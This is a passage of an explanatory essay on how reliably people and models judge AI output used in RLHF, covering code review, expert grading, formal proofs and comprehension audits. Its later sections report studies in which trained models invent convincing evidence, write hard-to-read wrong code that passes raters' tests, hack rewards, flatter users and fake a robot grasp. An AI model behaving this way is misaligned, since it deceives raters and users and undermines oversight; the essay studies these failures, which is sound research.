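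Jan Leike, who managed the wider OpenAI team that included the project, later described what appears to be the same experiment in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after leaving the company. He called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". Raters with a critic did slightly better on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise. The paper suggests this may be because the researchers had to sample many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but generated only one critique per solution. A critic given more computation might have done better.

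Raters in this test also had less than half as much time as those in the main study and could not run the code, so their mistakes could reflect these limits as well as a lack of skill. A developer could remove both limits by giving raters more time and letting them run the programs.

The paper concludes that typical people can no longer "consistently evaluate" model output without help, but Leike said in his talk that people hired to review answers from ChatGPT or Claude could usually tell whether they were good. Both can be true if most answers are easy to judge, but then the errors would be concentrated in the difficult answers, where a developer most needs the ratings to be right.

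OpenAI has since said that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can look through a whole project and run the code.

### When maintainers review code that passes the tests

More recent work has looked at experts reviewing code from projects they know well. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four maintainers of three open-source Python projects. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to shared code that other programmers can comment on and approve before someone merges them into the project.

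The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests of a coding benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. Nobody told them which were which. They accepted 68% of the human changes, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

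Some of these rejections were about style or project conventions. In other cases the maintainers thought the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem at all, which means they saw faults that the tests had missed. They reviewed the changes without the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR had already told them that the changes passed a set of tests. Knowing a project well seems to help people notice problems that tests don't cover.

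The results are less informative about how often experts are right. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes, which their projects had previously accepted. Much of this disagreement was probably about finishing touches, because they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. But METR had no independent check on the maintainers' verdicts, so we don't know how many rejections were mistaken or how many bugs remained in the changes they accepted.

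The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes an online survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who used language models for coding. Respondents said most kinds of bug were easy to identify, especially with an editor that checks code as it is written. The difficult ones were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions, and missed edge cases, such as the even-length list in the median example. An editor can flag a misspelled variable, but recognising a misunderstanding requires knowing what the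 program was supposed to do. These reports may also make bugs sound easier to catch than they are, since respondents could only describe bugs that someone had eventually found.

### When there is too much code to review

Even a skilled reviewer may miss bugs when there are hundreds of programs to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

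By April 2026 the company had roughly reached the goal, and it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The pull requests had also grown, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
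|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total had tripled. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, which works out at roughly nine times as many pull requests:

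3.1 × 32 / 11 ≈ 9

The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month, the same as before, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks like an effect of volume. Reviewers probably didn't become less skilled in such a short time, although some of the new ones may have known the code less well. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so we can't tell how many were careless.

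He and colleagues looked for signs that the code had got worse. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same repository than to add a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

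These steady merge and reversal rates don't show that the reviewers understood the code. The merge rate partly measures the reviewers' own decisions, so it would stay high if they began approving changes they hadn't read. A reversal requires someone to notice a problem and decide to undo the change, which may take a long time for a rare bug or a security flaw. The number of bad changes can also grow without raising the reversal rate if the number of pull requests grows just as fast. And if the models mostly wrote good code, careless approval would do little visible harm. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

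Reviewers at this company did not approve AI-authored code more readily than other code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. After the goal was announced, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The company adopted AI tools enthusiastically and set no limit on spending on them, so other companies may have seen a smaller increase in volume.

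Open-source projects don't show a clear trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at merged pull requests written by coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision). In mid-2025, no person had reviewed over 50% of them, but by early 2026 that share had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. So whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

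Other studies also disagree about how much review AI-assisted code gets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got them approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds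 of review for AI-generated code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference in rounds.

All of this work counts reviews, comments or rounds. Nobody had planted bugs in these projects, so the records can't show what share of the errors the reviewers caught.

The volume of code to review should be less of a problem for RLHF than for a software company. The company has to decide what to do with every change, but a developer training a model can choose how many answers people rate and leave the rest to the reward model. With the same budget, the developer could collect half as many comparisons and give raters twice as long for each. The extra time would help with bugs that a careful rater can find, but it would help less when the rater doesn't know the library or what the program is for. In that case, the developer may need to find a rater who does.

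## How well do specialists judge answers in medicine, science and mathematics?

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested how far general ability and a search engine can replace specialist knowledge. For their benchmark, *GPQA*, people who had or were studying for PhDs in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions about their own fields. Other specialists in the same field and people with similar training in a different field then answered the questions. Those from outside the field could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

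The specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly and the outsiders 34%. Each question had four options, so the outsiders did about as well as someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest:

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34

Answering a multiple-choice question is much like rating a model's answers, because the right answer is on the page and the person only has to recognise it. The outsiders did little better than chance, even though they had far longer than the few minutes a rater probably spends on a comparison. The gap between specialists and outsiders would be smaller on ordinary questions, since the writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong. The outsiders also saw only the options, whereas a rater can often read a model's reasoning.

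Even the specialists' score rises only to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards, so about a quarter of their answers still differ from the question writer's.

GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-5.2 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen partly because specialists had answered them correctly. PhD-holders whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored about 70% on that subset. If a specialist and a model made mistakes independently at these rates, then when only one of them was right, it would be the model about five times out of six. A specialist who marked an answer wrong whenever it differed from their own would mostly penalise correct answers. Reading the model's reasoning should help if the specialist is willing to change their mind.

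### Physicians grading health advice

Answers to health questions usually can't be scored as multiple choice. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria for answers in 5,000 health conversations. One criterion might be that the answer tells the user to seek emergency care. Each answer then gets several narrow judgments instead of one broad one, and developers can also use criteria like these to train models.

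Physicians still disagreed about whether answers met the criteria. Arora and colleagues compared the verdicts of individual physicians, and of GPT-4.1 acting as a grader, with those of other physicians. Their measure, macro F1, gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common verdict. Perfect agreement scores 1 and random guessing about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and in five of the seven themes it matched physicians' verdicts more closely than the average physician did.

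The researchers also asked physicians to write the best answers they could. Some physicians started from answers by models from September 2024 and improved them. Others started from answers by models from April 2025 and did not improve them on average. A grader model scored all the answers against the physicians' criteria, so any improvement that the criteria left out would not have counted. Physicians also don't normally write replies for a chatbot.

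This result is weaker evidence about judging answers than about writing them. A physician who can't improve the average answer might still catch one that recommends a dangerous dose. But experts commonly supervise a model by correcting its answers, and by early 2025 their corrections no longer raised the average score on this benchmark. The models involved are now well over a year old.

### Scientists assessing criticisms of papers

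Judging a research paper takes even narrower knowledge. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist took papers they felt qualified to assess. People had written some of the reviews for the journals, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest as agents that could search the web and open a paper's supplementary files and code.

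The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. The assessor decided whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The work took 469 hours.

Assessors judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper. But they judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48% for that reviewer. However, the models were told to raise at most five issues, all of them significant, while the human reviewers could also list typos. The assessment sheets also showed which reviews were written by AI, which might have influenced the verdicts in either direction.

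For 27 of the papers, two scientists assessed the same criticisms independently. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time, on evidence 88% and on significance 60%. The figure for correctness is less reassuring than it looks. The published agreement rates imply the following counts:

| Verdicts of the two assessors | Criticisms by people | Criticisms by AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both said correct | 470 | 273 | 743 |
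| One said correct, one incorrect | 87 | 42 | 129 |
| Both said incorrect | 11 | 25 | 36 |

Most of the agreement comes from criticisms that both scientists accepted. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only 36% of the time. Someone who accepted every criticism without reading it would have agreed with a scientist 89% of the time, more often than two scientists agreed with each other.

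Automatic assessment has the same problem. Kim and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, given the assessors' job, reached 88% agreement on correctness, which they describe as at or near the human level. Because the verdicts are so lopsided, that figure alone can't show whether the model recognises a wrong criticism.

Assessors agreed more about errors in AI criticisms than in human ones. If one assessor rejected an AI criticism, the other also rejected it 54% of the time, compared with 20% for a human criticism. One possible reason is that the AI reviewers had to quote the passages they objected to, which gave assessors something definite to check. The instructions probably added to the disagreement, because assessors had to mark a criticism incorrect if there was "any slight doubt" about any part of it, and they had no training session to settle how strictly to apply that rule.

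### What the assessors could confirm

Some criticisms were easy to settle by checking the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The assessor replied that the correction was in lines 489 to 496.

Judging other criticisms required knowledge that isn't in any paper. GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper from CERN did not document its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The assessor agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN keeps them internally and physicists in the field don't expect authors to publish them. A generalist with plenty of time might well have agreed with the model. Assessors mentioned this kind of mistake, applying a general standard that the field doesn't use, more often than any other weakness.

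Criticisms about code took the most work to confirm. One paper described a wireless health-monitoring patch that took up to 800 measurements a second. Gemini 3.0 Pro found a half-second pause in the patch's program, which would limit it to about two. The assessor read the code and found a programmers' note that the delay seemed necessary to avoid clogging the port. The assessor concluded that if the code was right, the paper's core data was wrong. The assessor could judge this flaw once the model had pointed it out, but said that a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

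Several assessors did not fully verify the criticisms they were judging. One thought a criticism of some genomics software seemed correct but had not read all of the code, so could not rule out that the missing check was somewhere else. Another wrote that a point about data analysis seemed valid but admitted not being an expert on it. A third had not run the code behind a criticism and assumed that the paper's authors would not have made such a mistake, but added that the problem would be significant if it was real. Kim and colleagues list that comment under criticisms that assessors judged incorrect.

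Two assessors, both competent to judge the point, disagreed about whether a paper had supplied its data files because they were looking at different files. One had downloaded an archive that contained the data. The other received a bundle in which the files were empty, but found the real ones on GitHub.

One assessor used AI to check four criticisms of a single paper, confirming three with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the fourth by asking Claude Opus 4.6, which replied that the claim was correct. One of the four had come from Claude Opus 4.5. The models may have been right every time, but the recorded verdicts depend more on them than on the scientist. If related models make the same mistakes, this kind of check would miss them.

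These comments come from a handful of papers, and assessors didn't have to explain how they reached each verdict, so we can't tell how many of the other verdicts involved a full check. The scientists spent a little over four hours on the average assessment, which typically covered more than 30 criticisms. That is under ten minutes per criticism, including the time to read the paper.

Reviewers also notice different problems. Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's report on the same paper, partly because editors often choose reviewers with different expertise. Even so, one specialist's approval is weak evidence that another specialist would have found no problems.

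### When the judges had done the work themselves

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors, who were unusually well prepared to judge the results, rejected them in both cases. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

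The authors had already worked on the same question, so they knew which approaches fail and could compare the answers with their own result. Kim and colleagues' assessors knew the field but had only a few hours to judge each paper. This difference might explain why the authors were confident enough to reject whole projects, though they may also have preferred their own approach. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at research.

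The study suggests that the best judge of a piece of research is someone who has just done it. Developers can find such judges for a test by using finished but unpublished papers, but not for the answers they would most like a model to produce, because nobody has done that work yet.

### What a formal proof settles

Mathematics seems to offer a way around this. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that makes every step of an argument explicit enough for a computer to check. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. OpenAI warned that the results without formal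 proofs could contain errors.

If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, a human reader no longer has to check each step. That makes proof checkers useful for rewarding a model in training as well as for testing it. But Lean only confirms that the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. Someone still has to check that the statement, definitions and assumptions express the theorem in the manuscript.

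Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. If a Lean file mistakenly defined "prime" as either 2 or any odd number greater than 1, the statement would be easy to prove, because 4 is 2 + 2 and any larger even number n is 3 + (n − 3). Lean would accept this proof, and the file's last line would look like a solution to Goldbach's conjecture.

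Anyone who knows what a prime is would catch that mistake. The definitions behind the Hodge conjecture are much harder, and perhaps only specialists could tell whether a formal version had left out a condition. Even so, reading the definitions and the final statement is usually less work than checking a long proof, so formal proofs save specialists a lot of effort. Lean can also list the basic assumptions that a proof relies on, which makes it easy to spot any that somebody has added.

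After the proof and the statement have both passed, mathematicians still want to know whether the result is new, whether it matters and whether the method will be useful elsewhere. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists assessing single criticisms agreed on significance only 60% of the time, and mathematicians may find it no easier to agree on the significance of a theorem.

If a manuscript has no formal proof, the reader has to follow the argument. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, list compelling but false proofs among the mistakes that AI models already make. Checking a release of 722 manuscripts by hand would take specialists nearly 2,900 hours at four hours each, roughly what Kim and colleagues' assessors spent. A new proof can easily take much longer to check.

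### Tasks with no agreed standard

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although they would struggle to write a rule for it. RLHF suits these tasks very well. The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

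Agreement among experts can't identify these tasks. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. A panel of them would have agreed and been wrong. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake because they could run experiments, notably Michelson and Morley's in 1887. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

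The paper is mainly about research on whether an AI system is safe. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the powerful system.

They also have to combine the results, which is hard. If three safety tests each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time and fail independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they share a false assumption that causes every miss, all three miss it 10% of the time. A reader who assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100, even if every test was reported accurately. To avoid this, someone has to understand the tests' designs well enough to see what they have in common.

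Human researchers make such mistakes as well. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch in AI-generated research, partly because training on human approval favours errors that people overlook. Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" while building a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. The model could infer from the name that it is being tested. Copies of one model also share training data and parameters, so they are likely to make the same errors. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of a paper 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from two people.

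The paper makes an argument about future research and doesn't measure how often reviewers miss such errors. Its category is also hard to apply in advance. Physicists learned only after better experiments that their judgement about the aether was flawed. A developer who already knew where experts go wrong could correct for it. The line between crisp and fuzzy tasks isn't sharp. Bowkis and colleagues point out that apparently crisp work, like running an experiment, contains many small judgement calls about what to test and how to read the results.

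### Auditing what people understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes checking, at AI companies, whether anyone understands the work behind a conclusion. This is possible even when nobody can check the conclusion directly. The proposal responds to figures such as the one from Anthropic, which reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request and a person supervises and approves the output. The definition doesn't require that person to understand the output.

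An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study its code and records. The people responsible would then attend a meeting at short notice, similar to a PhD oral examination. They would explain how they designed the work, what the software does, why they made the main decisions and how they analysed the results. They could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one person in the room would have to give an adequate answer.

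The standard varies with what a person could reasonably know. Contributors would need to understand the design, the software and the research process thoroughly, and know the findings well. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't. If they didn't meet the standard, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

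Auditors could only examine a sample. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 audits chosen at random give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure:

1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99

If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. This assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it half the time, the first case would need 35 audits instead of 17.

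Contributors might also cram before the meeting. The short notice should limit this, and auditors would ask what people understood when they approved the work, although a good bluffer could be hard to catch. The proposal rules out punishing individuals, which is meant to reduce the incentive to bluff. According to the paper, nobody has yet tried the method, and its grading standards need refinement.

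Even a well-run audit would not show that a conclusion is correct. Nineteenth-century physicists could have passed one by explaining the aether in detail. But when contributors fail the audit, the company learns that their approval of that work carries little information, which it couldn't learn from the approval itself or from a second person's agreement. Kim and colleagues' study had no such check, so it gave the same weight to an assessor who had traced a problem through the code as to one who had assumed the problem away.

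The auditors would need to understand the work about as well as the people they question. Under the proposal, they would have technical qualifications equivalent to a subject specialist's, an introduction to the company's systems like a new employee's, and enough time to prepare for each meeting. Few people outside the AI companies have that expertise, and the companies also need such people for research.

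## Does training on ratings teach models to mislead raters?

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 30 are obviously wrong and 10 are subtly wrong. If the task is to write a median function, an obviously wrong answer crashes on every list, and a subtly wrong one fails only on lists of even length. Raters approve 95% of the right answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 80% of the subtly wrong ones. They therefore approve 57 right answers, 3 obviously wrong ones and 8 subtly wrong ones.

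Subtle errors account for 10 of the 40 wrong answers (25%), but 8 of the 11 that raters approve (73%). Training makes answers like the approved ones more common, so it removes the errors that raters catch and leaves the ones they miss. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a function that fails on even-length lists by accident gets the same score as one written to hide that failure.

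### Fewer errors, but harder to catch

As a rough model of training, suppose each round makes every kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often raters approve it. The mix then changes as follows:

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 84% | 89% |
| Obviously wrong answers | 30% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Subtly wrong answers | 10% | 12% | 10.5% |
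| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | 27.5% | 61% | 77% |

The false positive rate in the last row nearly triples, although raters spot each kind of error just as well as before. The policy has still improved, because raters now approve between 8 and 9 wrong answers in every 100, down from 11. A rising false positive rate therefore doesn't show that a model has become worse.

The same process does harm when the policy has no right answers. Suppose a question is too hard for the policy, so it gives only the 40 wrong answers. After two rounds, the share of answers with subtle errors rises from 25% to 96%. Approval rises from 27.5% to 77% while accuracy stays at zero, so a developer who tracked only approval would see steady progress.

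Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. The optimal policy, as described earlier, weights each answer by exp(r/β). If a share p of the starting policy's answers have some property, training changes that share by

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / m

where m₁ is the average weight of the answers with the property, m₀ is the average weight of the others, and m is the average over all answers. With approval rates as the weights, the share of subtle errors in the example changes in the first round by 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.667) / 0.68, or about 0.018. This is the rise from 10% to 12% in the table.

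Subtle errors gain at first because many of the alternatives are obvious errors. By the second round nearly all the alternatives are right answers, which raters approve more often, so subtle errors start to decline. They would keep growing if raters preferred them to right answers. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the policy almost never makes the error, so training then has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues also show that heavier training can reverse the direction of the change, because a few rare answers with very high scores dominate the average. Even if a short training run looks safe, a longer one may not be.

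### An experiment with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often raters misjudged models' answers before and after RLHF training. It used two tasks with gold labels. In the first, the model was given a passage and a question about it, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three to five people with no time limit had settled each correct answer. In the second, the model wrote a Python program for an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, about 34 per problem. The starting models were Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters.

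Wen and colleagues trained these policies with three kinds of reward:

- A task-specific reward model for reading imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The verdicts came from an earlier experiment in which people had no time limit.
- A general reward model for reading learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
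- For programming there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so an automatic check stood in for the raters. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The programming reward imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59. Raters' verdicts correlated with each other only slightly more strongly, at 0.63, and with true correctness at 0.49.

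The reading raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. The programming raters were 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Before the main study, Wen and colleagues dropped people who did badly in practice rounds, especially those who accepted whatever the model argued. The remaining raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

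| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

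The raters hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The programming evidence is statistically the weakest, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

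The raters' comments help explain what changed. The untrained reading policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, it defended the same answer throughout, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

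Wrong programs also became less readable after training. They had fewer helper functions, more complicated branching, and fewer of the lines that raters checked first, such as ones that might read past the end of a list. For one problem, the model's program before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and raters found its mistake easily because the faulty check was in its own function. After training, the model's program used tangled nested loops and passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed every test the raters wrote.

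As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

They also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. A similar method had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Their method did little better than guessing on the policy trained with the two simplest tests. We would expect this if the policy's internal activity didn't represent a deception, though the method could also have missed one.

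### What the reward models couldn't see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. They found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage while the policy was training. Each received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

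The policy didn't receive the full passages either, because the code cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The original paper doesn't mention the cuts or the missing passages.

This closely resembles the case of the 40 wrong answers. The policy could guess correctly half the time but usually had no way to do better, so it could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The policy also learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

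They then corrected this one setting. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, which required switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer texts. They also had the policy give its reasoning before its answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking (scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure) disappeared. An appendix gives the rise during training as 36% to 70%. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so some early answers probably named neither, and part of that gain may have come from learning the required format.

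In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the full passages had helped. But by their definition, reward hacking had already disappeared before they restored the passages, so the new model or instructions must have helped remove it. Their definition also requires accuracy to fall as the reward rises, so it would exclude a policy that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same. Wen and colleagues reported something close to that.

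The challenge has other limits. Chandna and colleagues didn't show any answers to human raters, so they don't know whether the corrected policy's remaining errors had become harder for raters to catch. That could happen even if accuracy improved, because accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together, as in the first example. The researchers also didn't retrain the programming policy or correct the setting with the task-specific reward model.

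They did examine the programming code and found that it cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might explain why the programs became dense and hard to read. The reward can't have favoured unreadable code directly, because it only checked whether a program passed two tests.

A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from the original authors. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They left out the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and they point out that other developers' training software also cuts long inputs. They argue that the misleading behaviour was unintended because they never instructed the policy to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They accept that intention is a matter of degree, but stand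 by their claim.

The point about time is reasonable, since at an ordinary reading speed a rater could read only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But a rater can search the passage for a quotation, which a reward model that never receives the passage can't do. The reply also doesn't explain why the policy should have so little chance of finding the right answer. Most developers would want their model to read the text it is answering questions about.

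The reading results therefore show what can happen when the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads raters. The programming result is more reliable, since most problem descriptions were complete and the reward resembled the raters' own checks. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of that effect. However, the policy trained against two fixed tests rather than a model of human ratings, so the programming result is also an example of a policy exploiting automatic tests.

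### A hand in front of the camera

The simulated robot hand described earlier, which only appeared to grasp an object, is an older case that doesn't depend on any of these choices. It comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The software had no representation of what the person could see, but blocking the view from the right angle looked like success, so training reinforced it.

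The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This simple repair worked because someone had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. The example is a single anecdote, with no measurement of how often raters were fooled. It shows that training on ratings can produce misleading behaviour without any intent to mislead, but not that it usually does.

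### Agreeing with the user

Researchers have studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, in much more detail than other kinds of misleading answers. This error is especially hard to catch when the user is also the rater, because someone who holds a false belief has little reason to object to an answer that repeats it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. In existing data from human raters, the raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. People and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and training against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful. Wen and colleagues note that the study with human judges used answers from a model told to deceive.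 That study shows that such answers can persuade people, but not that training would produce them.

Agreeing with a user isn't always a mistake, and later work tries to separate deserved agreement from undeserved. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The grader matched human verdicts about 92% of the time. They applied it to three public sets of human comparisons. Each gap below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

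| Data | Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

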